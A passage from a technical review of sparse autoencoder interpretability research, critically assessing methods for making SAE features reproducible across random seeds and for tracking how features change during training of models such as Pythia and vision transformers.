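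However, some latents were nearly the same in both SAEs but resembled no true feature. They seldom fired, and each SAE had about 15 of them in some runs and about 5 in others, apparently depending on the starting weights. MFR therefore also restarts an SAE if too many of its latents are inactive, which often shows within the first 100 training steps. Restarting alone raised the correlation to 0.668. Adding the penalty to the restarts eliminated the false latents and helped the SAEs recover more of the true features, but changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4 per cent.

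The description of the synthetic data is inconsistent. According to the procedure, each vector combines three features from one of twelve groups, but Marks and colleagues count 36 active features, which would require three from every group. If only three were active, $K = 36$ was twelve times too high, which may have caused the false latents.

Agreement between the coupled SAEs mainly shows that the penalty works. The correlation of 0.625 came from SAEs that had not influenced each other, but when the loss rewards agreement, a latent may have a counterpart only because one SAE has moved towards the other. If many pairs of directions describe a plane equally well, two coupled SAEs would settle on the same pair, but which pair would still depend on their starting weights. Another two coupled SAEs could therefore settle on a different pair.

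A proper test would be to train two separate groups of SAEs and compare one SAE from each. Marks and colleagues do not report such a test. Their synthetic result is indirect evidence, because SAEs that recover the true features must resemble one another. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the same feature, their cosine similarity with each other is at least 0.80.

That reasoning cannot be used for a real network, where the true features are unknown. Marks and colleagues trained five coupled SAEs on the first feedforward layer of GPT-2 small, with $K$ from 6 to 30. At $K = 6$ the reconstruction error fell by 17.5 per cent, from 0.00160 to 0.00132 (they report 21.21 per cent because they divide by the lower value). At $K = 30$ it rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114. On recordings of brain activity, reconstruction also improved at low $K$ and worsened at high $K$, as one might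 expect if the penalty pulls SAEs with different budgets towards a compromise.

The SAEs on GPT-2 were also very poor, probably because they were trained on only 2 million tokens. GPT-2's prediction loss when it used their reconstructions was 9.4 to 10.1 with MFR and 9.7 to 10.8 without it, compared with 3.12 for the unaltered model. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Dictionaries this inaccurate are not much use for judging whether MFR finds the network's features.

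### Penalising large weights

MFR multiplies the cost of training by the number of SAEs. A cheaper option is to penalise the size of a single SAE's weights, as Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, did with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_w \big( \|W_{\text{enc}}\|_p^p + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_p^p \big)$$

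With $p = 1$ the last term is the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1), and with $p = 2$ it is the sum of the squared weights (L2). This L1 penalty acts on the weights, unlike the usual L1 penalty on activations.

Their motivation is that sparsity alone does not determine a unique solution, so a preference for small weights may select one. If a latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, its encoder row $\mathbf{e}$ must satisfy $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d} = 1$ for the latent to activate at the right strength when only that direction is present. Many rows satisfy this, but the shortest is $\mathbf{d}$ itself, so an L2 penalty pulls the encoder row towards $\mathbf{d}$ and removes components that may differ between seeds. The penalty also shrinks latents that contribute little, because it acts on them at every step, whereas reconstruction counteracts it only when they fire.

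The first experiment used the MNIST digits, with 784 pixels per image, 1,568 latents and three seeds. Jedryszek and Crook combined the penalties with two common training choices. In tied initialisation, each decoder direction starts as a copy of its encoder row, and a unit-norm constraint then keeps the decoder direction at length 1. They counted shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, which covers encoder rows as well as decoder directions:

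| Tied start and unit norm | Weight penalty | Mean maximum cosine | Decoder match above 0.7 | Shared, all latents | Shared, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.240 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No | L1 | 0.326 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| No | L2 | 0.506 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Yes | None | 0.478 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Yes | L1 | 0.549 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Yes | L2 | 0.386 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

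Jedryszek and Crook report the main result as a rise in shared live latents from 1.9 to 22.5 per cent, although their table gives the lower figure as 1.74. Unusually, they count a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder row and its decoder direction exceeds 0.1, however often it fires.

Only part of the rise comes from counting just the surviving latents. Among all 1,568 latents, the number shared rose from about 27 to about 197 with L2 and about 221 with L1. Looser measures fell under L2, with the mean maximum cosine dropping from 0.478 to 0.386. L2 therefore produced more close matches between complete latents but made decoder directions less reproducible on average, presumably because the average includes the latents it had shrunk.

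The second experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, with tied initialisation and unit-norm decoder directions. The L2 penalty raised the share of live latents that three seeds had in common from under 2 to about 35 per cent, and results were similar for $K$ between 40 and 320. When latents were matched by decoder cosine similarity alone, the share with a match above 0.7 rose from under 10 to about 50 per cent.

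About 90 per cent of the latents collapsed under the penalty. At $K = 40$ only 1,699 were left, so the 35 per cent that were shared amount to about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents would be largely as consistent, but they did not train one. The synthetic tests in *Position* support their suspicion, since surplus latents lowered agreement between runs there. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* arrived at a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000, or 0.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for Jedryszek and Crook, so it offers little support for their suggestion that different methods converge on dictionaries of similar size.

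The unregularised baseline was also unusually inconsistent. Lim and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at $K = 64$ and found a match in both other runs for 64 per cent of the latents. Jedryszek and Crook reached only about 50 per cent with the penalty. Lim and colleagues used half as many latents, which may explain some of the difference, as may training length or the choice of layer. It is not known whether the penalty would improve on a baseline that is already fairly consistent.

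Orthogonality does not seem to explain the improvement. Agreement between seeds rose with L2 at both $K = 40$ and $K = 320$, but the average absolute cosine among live decoder directions barely changed at $K = 40$, from 0.043 without L2 to 0.042 with it. At $K = 320$ it fell from 0.035 to 0.028.

### Matching each encoder row to its decoder direction

The L2 penalty makes $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ similar as a side effect. Aligned training, which Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose, constrains their relation directly, without a penalty weight to choose. It requires

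$$\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i = 1 \quad \text{for every latent } i$$

Training adjusts a free vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ and calculates the encoder row from it:

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{a}_i + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

For example, if $\mathbf{d}_i = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{a}_i = (0.4, 0.5)$, the formula adds 0.6 times the decoder direction and gives $\mathbf{e}_i = (1, 0.5)$.

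The argument for setting $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ to 1 assumes an SAE with a single latent and no biases. If the input is $s\,\mathbf{d}$, the encoder outputs $s\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d})$, which equals the strength $s$ only if $\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d} = 1$. In a full dictionary, the other active latents also affect this output, so the best value need not be exactly 1.

To support the constraint, Brzozowski and Chung observe that the products in existing SAEs for three language models fall into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, the product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely another, larger SAE reproduced the latent, so the larger SAE tended not to find latents with a product near 0. The correlation does not show that forcing the product to 1 would make those latents reproducible.

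The constraint is also weaker than the word "aligned" suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, it fixes one degree of freedom in each encoder row and leaves 2,303. With $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$, the row $(1, 10)$ satisfies the constraint even though its cosine with $\mathbf{d}$ is 0.1. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint removes a rotational freedom that lets seeds drift apart, but most of that freedom remains. Any benefit probably comes from how the new parameters change training. Weight tying, which makes the encoder row and the decoder direction identical, is much more restrictive. In Brzozowski and Chung's comparison, it reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction.

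Aligned training was compared with standard training on SAEs with 4,096 to 65,536 latents, using 50 million tokens for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. At the same L0, the aligned SAEs reconstructed activations better in most settings. About 20 per cent of the latents in the standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents were dead, and aligned training reduced this to nearly zero.

There is less evidence on seeds. Brzozowski and Chung compared two runs of TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B at $K = 20$. They plot the distance between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run during training. The aligned SAEs were closer to each other throughout, and the gap appeared early, but the text doesn't include numbers for it.

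Fewer dead latents could produce part of this gap. Dead latents receive little training, so their directions differ between seeds. If 20 per cent of latents had a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.1 and the rest 0.8, the average would be 0.66, and reviving the dead ones could raise it to 0.8 without making any other latent more reproducible. Comparing only live latents would separate the two effects.

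Aligned training has no built-in protection against absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' model, with parent direction $\mathbf{u}$ and child direction $\mathbf{v}$, both latents satisfy the constraint whatever the degree of absorption $\delta$:

$$(\mathbf{u} - \delta\mathbf{v}) \cdot \mathbf{u} = 1, \qquad \mathbf{v} \cdot (\mathbf{v} + \delta\mathbf{u}) = 1$$

Two aligned SAEs could therefore agree perfectly on a dictionary with full absorption. The L2 penalty is slightly better at discouraging absorption, because absorption adds $2\delta^2$ to the weights' sum of squares.

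### Reproducing the codes as well as the directions

Two SAEs can learn the same directions and still activate different latents on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define reproducibility for both. Let $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{f}'$ be the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering of the latents $\Pi$ (which may also flip signs) satisfies

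$$\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) - \Pi\,\mathbf{f}'(\mathbf{x})\|_2 \leq \epsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \leq \epsilon_D$$

for almost every input. The definition sets no limit on $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$, so it is informative only when both are small. It also concerns agreement between runs and not the recovery of true features, which Nelson and colleagues consider impossible to check without knowing them.

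Some dictionaries provably do not determine a unique code. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Both codes reconstruct the vector perfectly with two latents, but they have no latents in common. The proof uses a dictionary constructed for the purpose, so it does not show how often SAE training produces one like it.

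Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes TopK in two ways, and a second version, iSAE-ME, adds a third:

- AbsTopK, an existing activation function, keeps the $K$ activations that are largest in absolute value. TopK dictionaries often contain a direction and its near-opposite, and a latent that can be negative replaces both.
- A penalty discourages overlap between latents that compete for the same input. For the set $S$ of the $2K$ strongest latents before sparsification, it is an estimate of

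$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \neq j \in S} (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)^2$$

- A multistep encoder revises the code five times, $\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathrm{AbsTopK}(S'\mathbf{z} + W(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}))$, where $S'$ is a learned matrix that lets each latent's activation affect the others.

Nelson and colleagues write $R(S)$ in terms of eigenvalues, but it is the same sum when the directions have length 1. It is therefore an orthogonality penalty that leaves out pairs of latents unlikely to be active together. It would still penalise two siblings such as "beagle" and "poodle" if both respond strongly to the same dog.

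A theorem connects the penalty with the definition. If two SAEs reconstruct almost every input to within an error $\epsilon$, have little overlap among co-active latents and meet two conditions on the variety of codes, then their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, and the differences vanish as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, found that one of the conditions was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

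The other condition requires that, for every latent, two independent inputs sometimes share that latent and no other, which excludes hierarchies. In a clean code, "short" fires only together with "starts with S", so any two inputs that share "short" also share "starts with S". Under full absorption, "short" fires alone and can satisfy the condition. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that runs will agree on the clean code for related concepts.

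On synthetic data, the combined changes made dictionaries from different runs almost identical. Nelson and colleagues generated vectors from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. The mean cosine between matched directions from two runs was 0.606 for TopK, 0.935 for AbsTopK and 0.999 for iSAE-ME. However, the true features had positive and negative strengths, and a TopK SAE needs two latents to represent one such feature, so 4,096 latents could cover only half of the true dictionary. A TopK SAE with 8,192 latents would have been a fairer comparison.

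The penalty did not improve the result in this test, since iSAE reached 0.933. The encoder mattered more. Given the directions learned with AbsTopK, a slower search for the best code chose nearly the same latents in both runs, but the SAE's own encoder did not. The multistep encoder removed this difference.

On real activations the methods had to trade reconstruction against agreement. All the SAEs in the following table had 4,096 latents and $K = 40$. Overlap is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either, and code error is the distance between the two codes relative to their length:

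| Network | SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine of directions | Overlap of active latents | Code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
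| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

Nelson and colleagues claim lower reconstruction error and improved stability in their abstract, but neither version of their method clearly achieves both. iSAE-ME reconstructs best, but its directions and active latents agree less across runs than TopK's on both networks. It agrees better than TopK only on code error, and only on Pythia. The most consistent SAE on Pythia is AbsTopK, which others had already proposed. Its overlap of 0.631 means that two runs typically share about 31 of their 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK.

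Adding the penalty to AbsTopK lowered the overlap on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2, and the directions agreed slightly less in both cases. The theorem is of little help here, because the inputs had length 1 and the remaining errors were between 15 and 24 per cent of the inputs' squared length, far from the limit in which its guarantee becomes tight.

The multistep encoder may also be hard to scale. If $S'$ is a full matrix, it has 16.8 million entries for 4,096 latents, more than twice as many as the ordinary encoder and decoder together. For 65,536 latents it would have 4.3 billion.

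### Building directions from data points

Archetypal SAEs restrict where decoder directions can lie. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) adapts the idea from archetypal analysis, a 1994 statistical method that describes data as mixtures of extreme examples. Each direction must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. If the only data points were (1, 0) and (0, 1), a direction could be (0.3, 0.7) but not (1, −1).

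Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduced them to 32,000 centroids with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar points and represents each group by its mean. The relaxed version (RA-SAE) also allows small departures from the hull:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \quad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \leq \delta$$

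The rows of $D$ are the decoder directions, and the rows of $C$ are the fixed centroids. Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and the departures $\Lambda$.

Fel and colleagues argue that ordinary dictionary directions can move away from the data. One part of the training update pulls a direction towards the activations on which its latent fires. The other part depends on the dictionary's current directions, and therefore on the random seed. Keeping directions inside the convex hull of the data should limit the effect of this second part.

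How much the hull rules out depends on where the origin lies. Fel and colleagues report standardising the activations, which puts their mean at zero. This mean is also the average of the k-means centroids, weighted by cluster size, so the origin lies inside the hull, and the hull contains points in every direction the centroids span. The constraint then limits a decoder vector's length but not its direction. Without standardisation, the constraint keeps all decoder vectors in a cone around the mean, so any two point in somewhat similar directions.

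Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 latents on DINOv2 and compared four runs by one-to-one matching. They reported a mean cosine of 0.542 for TopK and 0.927 for RA-SAE, with almost the same explained variance (89.5 and 89.3 per cent). Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method, scored 0.933 but explained only 55 per cent of the variance. Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts change between runs, but it could equally mean that every latent has a cosine of 0.5 with its counterpart.

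They also tested the method on image collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 kinds. For each kind, they measured how accurately a single latent could indicate whether the object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy averaged 0.945 for RA-SAE and 0.814 for TopK. Baseline accuracy is high, because in a set of 20 a latent that never indicates an object would be right 80 per cent of the time. Still, the gain is evidence for the method that doesn't depend on agreement between seeds.

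### Ending alike and converging

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the archetypal runs agree because they start from the same dictionary. In Fel and colleagues' published code, each latent starts with all its weight on one centroid and no departure from it. K-means gives the same centroids whenever its data and seed are the same. Changing the training seed therefore changes the encoder and the order of the data, but every run starts with the same decoder directions. By contrast, the runs in Paulo and Belrose and in *Position* started from different decoder directions.

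The critics have an interest in the outcome because they also propose a competing method, aligned training, and their paper on it cites this objection. Their experiments should be judged on their design, which is simple enough for others to repeat.

Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilisation" for convergence from different starting points. A method can achieve stability by starting all runs in the same place and barely moving them, so only stabilisation suggests that the data determine the result. To distinguish the two, Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between two dictionaries throughout training, as 1 minus the cosine between nearest neighbours. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and $K = 20$ on layer 6 activations of Pythia-160M from 50 million tokens.

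Ordinary TopK SAEs started far apart and ended about 0.17 apart. Archetypal SAEs with the usual initialisation stayed at a distance of zero throughout, so this setup could not show whether they converge. When Brzozowski and Chung randomised the weights $W$ and the departures $\Lambda$, two archetypal SAEs started about 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart. The constraint did not prevent convergence, but the archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary ones, even though they still shared their centroids.

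A second experiment separated the constraint from the starting point. It used the DINOv2 example that Fel and colleagues provide, which contains images of rabbits only, and text from WikiText-103 for Pythia-160M. Distances here use one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement:

| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
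| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint off | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the centroids is more consistent than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs better. The last two rows are identical because turning off the constraint makes the archetypal SAE an ordinary one with the same start, so they count as one result.

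This is good evidence that a shared start is enough to produce agreement without the constraint. The constraint may still help at other settings, since Brzozowski and Chung tried only one set of hyperparameters, one class of images and one layer of one language model. Their archetypal SAE explained much less variance on Pythia than the ordinary one, whereas Fel and colleagues' relaxed version nearly matched TopK on DINOv2, so Brzozowski and Chung may have tested a poorly tuned version. Their results also differ more than one would expect. On the same layer of Pythia, archetypal SAEs with the usual start ended at a distance of zero in one experiment and 0.170 in the other, perhaps because the training data and length of training differed.

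Another objection to the metric is that if all activations share a large mean, every centroid contains it, so even unrelated centroids have a positive cosine similarity. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine similarity between centroids of 0.362 on Pythia and 0.298 on DINOv2, and both fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean. Standardisation would also remove the mean, but they found no such step in Fel and colleagues' example notebook or software library. The notebook is only a small demonstration, so the published results may still have used standardisation.

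Fel and colleagues' measurement of stable rank fits the objection but suggests a limited effect. The stable rank of a dictionary is its total squared length divided by the squared length along its dominant direction. It was 5.89 for RA-SAE and 141.6 for TopK, so a single direction accounts for 17 per cent of the total squared length in the RA-SAE dictionary and 0.7 per cent in the TopK one. A shared component as large as RA-SAE's could give unrelated latents of equal length an average cosine of up to 0.17. That is too little to explain the difference between 0.542 and 0.927, so the common start is more likely to be the main cause.

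*Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, March 2025), a post about the method, attributes the agreement to the hull, because directions can no longer "float off arbitrarily". The post predates the objection and does not answer it. The objection does not apply to the results on image collages, although none of those comparisons includes the same control, a TopK SAE that starts from the centroids.

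Starting from the same centroids can still help others reproduce a dictionary. Researchers could publish the centroids with the training code, and this would work for any type of SAE. To test whether the data determine the directions, each run would need its own centroids, calculated from a separate sample of activations with a separate seed. Neither side has reported that test. It would be fairer to the archetypal method than a test that starts from random weights, because it keeps the k-means start and measures only whether different samples lead to the same dictionary.

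## How do features change during training, and can the change be penalised?

A dictionary that describes a network well at one point in training may not describe it well later. Here "stability" means a lack of such drift. Researchers study drift using checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. They can fit a new dictionary to each checkpoint, fit a single dictionary to all of them, or keep one dictionary fixed and record how its representation of the network's activations changes.

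### How a new dictionary can imitate change

Because SAEs differ by seed, SAEs from two checkpoints would disagree about some latents even if the network had not changed. Paulo and Belrose's two runs on Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their latents. Suppose SAEs from two checkpoints shared 30 per cent, when about 42 per cent would have matched with no change in the network. If seed differences and real change act independently, the share of features that persisted is 0.30/0.42, or about 71 per cent, so about 29 per cent changed rather than 70 per cent.

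The error grows when researchers follow latents through a chain of checkpoints. If each new SAE recovered a random 42 per cent of the previous one's latents, only $0.42^5 \approx 1.3$ per cent would remain after five matches, even if the network itself never changed. The real figure would be higher, since some latents reappear with almost every seed and others with almost none.

The remedy is to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint with different seeds, match their latents using the study's own rule, and report how many match. None of the three tracking studies below reports this control.

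### Following directions on Pythia

The Pythia language models suit this work because each has 154 public checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start each new SAE from the weights of the SAE for the previous checkpoint, a method they call SAE-Track. Latent 100 in one SAE is therefore the successor of latent 100 in the one before, so they don't need to match latents. On Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million.

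They justify the shared numbering with a theorem that one training step moves an activation vector by at most about $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradient, and $L$ is an upper bound on how strongly the activations respond to the weights. Over $n$ steps, the bound on the movement is $n$ times as large. In their example schedule, checkpoints from step 23,000 onwards are 5,000 steps apart, so the bound between them is 5,000 times the one-step bound and gives little assurance.

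Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction during training with its direction at the final checkpoint. The cosine similarities were low at first, rose quickly in a middle phase and then levelled off at high values. Many directions kept changing after the latent's meaning, judged from the inputs that activated it most, had settled. Latents for single tokens existed before any training, presumably because even random weights preserve the token's identity. Latents for broader concepts formed gradually. One example is a latent for user authentication, which fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()".

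A rising similarity to the final direction is weak evidence by itself, because anything that moves gradually, even at random, tends to get closer to its end point over time. The slow-fast-slow timing is more informative, but the SAE also receives more training at every checkpoint, so its directions might move even if the network did not change. Starting each SAE from the previous one can also hide change, because a short training run tends to find a solution close to where it started.

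Xu and colleagues also ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint and obtained similar curves, which is evidence against the worry that early SAEs use up latents needed for later concepts. However, the backward chain starts from the final dictionary, so similarity to that dictionary would again be highest near the end of the network's training. They also trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint and compared its loss, explained variance and L0 with those of the tracked SAE, but did not compare individual latents. Continuing to train an SAE on one fixed checkpoint, for as many tokens as the chain uses, would show how much of the movement comes from SAE training rather than from changes in the network.

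Their measure of how far a concept has formed has a related weakness. For latent $i$ they take the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint and calculate, at each earlier checkpoint $t$,

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{these inputs}) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random inputs})$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the average cosine between pairs of activation vectors. $M_i$ rose smoothly for most concepts. But choosing inputs because the final network groups them together favours a rising curve. Choosing them at an early checkpoint would show whether other groups dissolve.

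### Births, deaths and survival

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at each of seven checkpoints. They matched latents one to one by the correlation between their activations on 20,000 tokens, accepting matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an active latent as a birth if it had no match at the previous checkpoint, and as a death if it had no match at the next.

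The paper reports 1,288,000 birth events in Pythia-160M during the first 1,000 training steps and 154,000 during the next 9,000. A birth event is one token on which a new latent fires. The rate per step therefore fell 75-fold, though the paper's text says about 40-fold. The longer second interval alone accounts for a factor of nine, so the rate would fall by that much even if seed differences produced the same number of false births at every transition.

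Survival depended strongly on how broadly a latent fired. In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest quarter. But *Position* found that frequently firing latents also match much better between seeds, so survival may partly measure how easily a new SAE rediscovers a latent.

Stecher and colleagues focus on 51 latents in Pythia-160M that persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Only 37 were present at all six, or 1.2 per cent of the 3,198 latents active at step 1,000. This is close to the 1.3 per cent calculated above for a network that never changes, so high turnover need not mean that the network's features changed. The comparison is rough, because Paulo and Belrose used a different matching rule and trained for much longer. The count is also far below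 the roughly 340 latents implied by the survival rate (43 per cent of a quarter of 3,198). An additional criterion for counting a latent as persistent might explain the difference.

Seed differences are probably large in this study, because the SAEs had very little training. An SAE with 49,152 latents was trained for 4,000 steps of 64 activation vectors each, or about five vectors per latent. Ghosh and colleagues' SAE shared only 2 per cent of its latents with a longer-trained reference even after 5 million tokens. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other random starts, the number of persistent latents varied by at most 12 per cent, but similar totals do not show that the same latents persisted.

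Switching off all 51 persistent latents raised Pythia-160M's prediction loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for 49 latents that also fired broadly but had shorter histories. The confidence intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). The difference was clearer on Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively. In Pythia-160M, almost the whole effect came from 19 latents that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Switching off the other 32, which had clearer descriptions, raised the loss by only 0.001.

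The persistent latents' firing patterns were largely settled by step 1,000, while their decoder directions continued to change. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that directions move after meanings settle. Part of the contrast comes from the selection rule, which kept only latents whose firing stayed similar, regardless of how their directions changed.

Pythia-160M provides much better evidence of real change. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in layer 11 fell from 612 to 39. The layer's activations, measured without an SAE, also changed over the same period. Their effective rank fell from 84 to 28 and their largest value from 108 to 15. Training the final checkpoint's SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the number of active latents, from 37 to 38.

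### Movement between layers in vision transformers

A feature may also move from one layer to another. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) looked for this in ViT-Tiny, a small 12-layer image classifier, during 300 passes through its training images. They trained SAEs with 960 latents and compared each latent with other layers and checkpoints in two ways.

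One comparison applies the latent's own SAE to the activations at the other location and calculates the rank correlation between its old and new activations. The other takes the latent's best rank correlation with any latent of an SAE trained at that location. The final score is the higher of the two:

$$r = \max\big(s_{\text{same SAE}},\; s_{\text{best match in new SAE}}\big)$$

Using the same SAE avoids differences caused by the random seed, but can miss a feature that survives in a different direction. A new SAE can find the rotated feature, but may miss it because of its seed. Taking the higher of the two scores makes missed features less likely but accidental matches more likely.

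The threshold for presence adds to this risk. A latent counts as present wherever its score exceeds half of its best score outside the starting location. If that best score were only 0.1, the latent would count as present wherever it scored above 0.05, even if it had no real counterpart anywhere.

With these rules, Järve and colleagues found that most migration happened early in training and towards earlier layers, with average shifts of up to about 2.5 layers. Migration towards deeper layers never affected more than about 4 per cent of latents from any starting location. Latents in deeper layers also settled sooner. Järve and colleagues leave repetition with several seeds to future work. Reporting the same-SAE scores separately would require no new training and would show which trends remain without the seed-dependent comparison.

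### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for several networks or checkpoints at once, which avoids matching features afterwards. Previous work trained crosscoders on activations from hundreds of millions of tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one to the readout, the matrix that turns a language model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. The readout has one row per token in the vocabulary, so the crosscoder can be fitted without any text.

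Let $x_v^{(t)}$ be the row for token $v$ at checkpoint $t$, after centring and rescaling. The crosscoder gives each token a single code $z_v$ for all checkpoints, but has a separate encoder $E^{(t)}$ and decoder $D^{(t)}$ for each:

$$z_v = \sum_t \big(x_v^{(t)}E^{(t)} + b_E^{(t)}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_v^{(t)} = \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)} D_f^{(t)} + b_D^{(t)}$$

The activation $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ equals $z_{v,f}$ if $z_{v,f}\,\|D_f^{(t)}\|$ exceeds a learned threshold, and is 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a token's code for one latent is 2 at every checkpoint and the threshold is 1. If the decoder vector has length 0.3 at an early checkpoint, the product is 0.6 and the latent is off. If the length later grows to 0.8, the product is 1.6 and the latent turns on.

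On Pythia-160M, He and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate SAEs for each checkpoint. The crosscoder's explained variance was within 0.1 of the separate SAEs' at every checkpoint, and it activated only 1.9 to 3.5 per cent of its latents, compared with 11 to 14 per cent. The crosscoder was considerably sparser, but a gap of 0.1 is not small. If a separate SAE explained 0.95 of the variance and the crosscoder 0.85, the crosscoder's error would be three times as large. Because the two also differ in sparsity, the comparison does not show which would reconstruct better at equal L0. It also does not show whether the result carries over from readout weights to activations.

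The shared code also restricts which changes a crosscoder can represent. At each checkpoint, a latent is active on the tokens whose code exceeds a cutoff, and only the cutoff varies between checkpoints. A latent can therefore gain or lose tokens, but it cannot switch from one group of tokens to an unrelated one, as some of Xu and colleagues' latents did. A crosscoder would have to represent such a switch as one latent fading and another emerging.

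How a latent appears to change during training can also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder covers. In Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of latents peaked early and decayed when the crosscoder covered all of training, but only 0.02 per cent did when it started at step 256. The timing of the largest changes varied less between crosscoders. In 20 of 21 crosscoders for Pythia models, the main reorganisation of the readout fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, and in the remaining one it fell in the adjacent window. Measures of raw movement in the weights, which need no dictionary, peaked slightly earlier.

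A direction may also change without affecting the network's behaviour. Just before the readout, Pythia multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Doubling one of these factors and halving the corresponding entries of the readout would change the directions of the readout's rows but not the model's predictions.

### Penalising drift in a frozen dictionary

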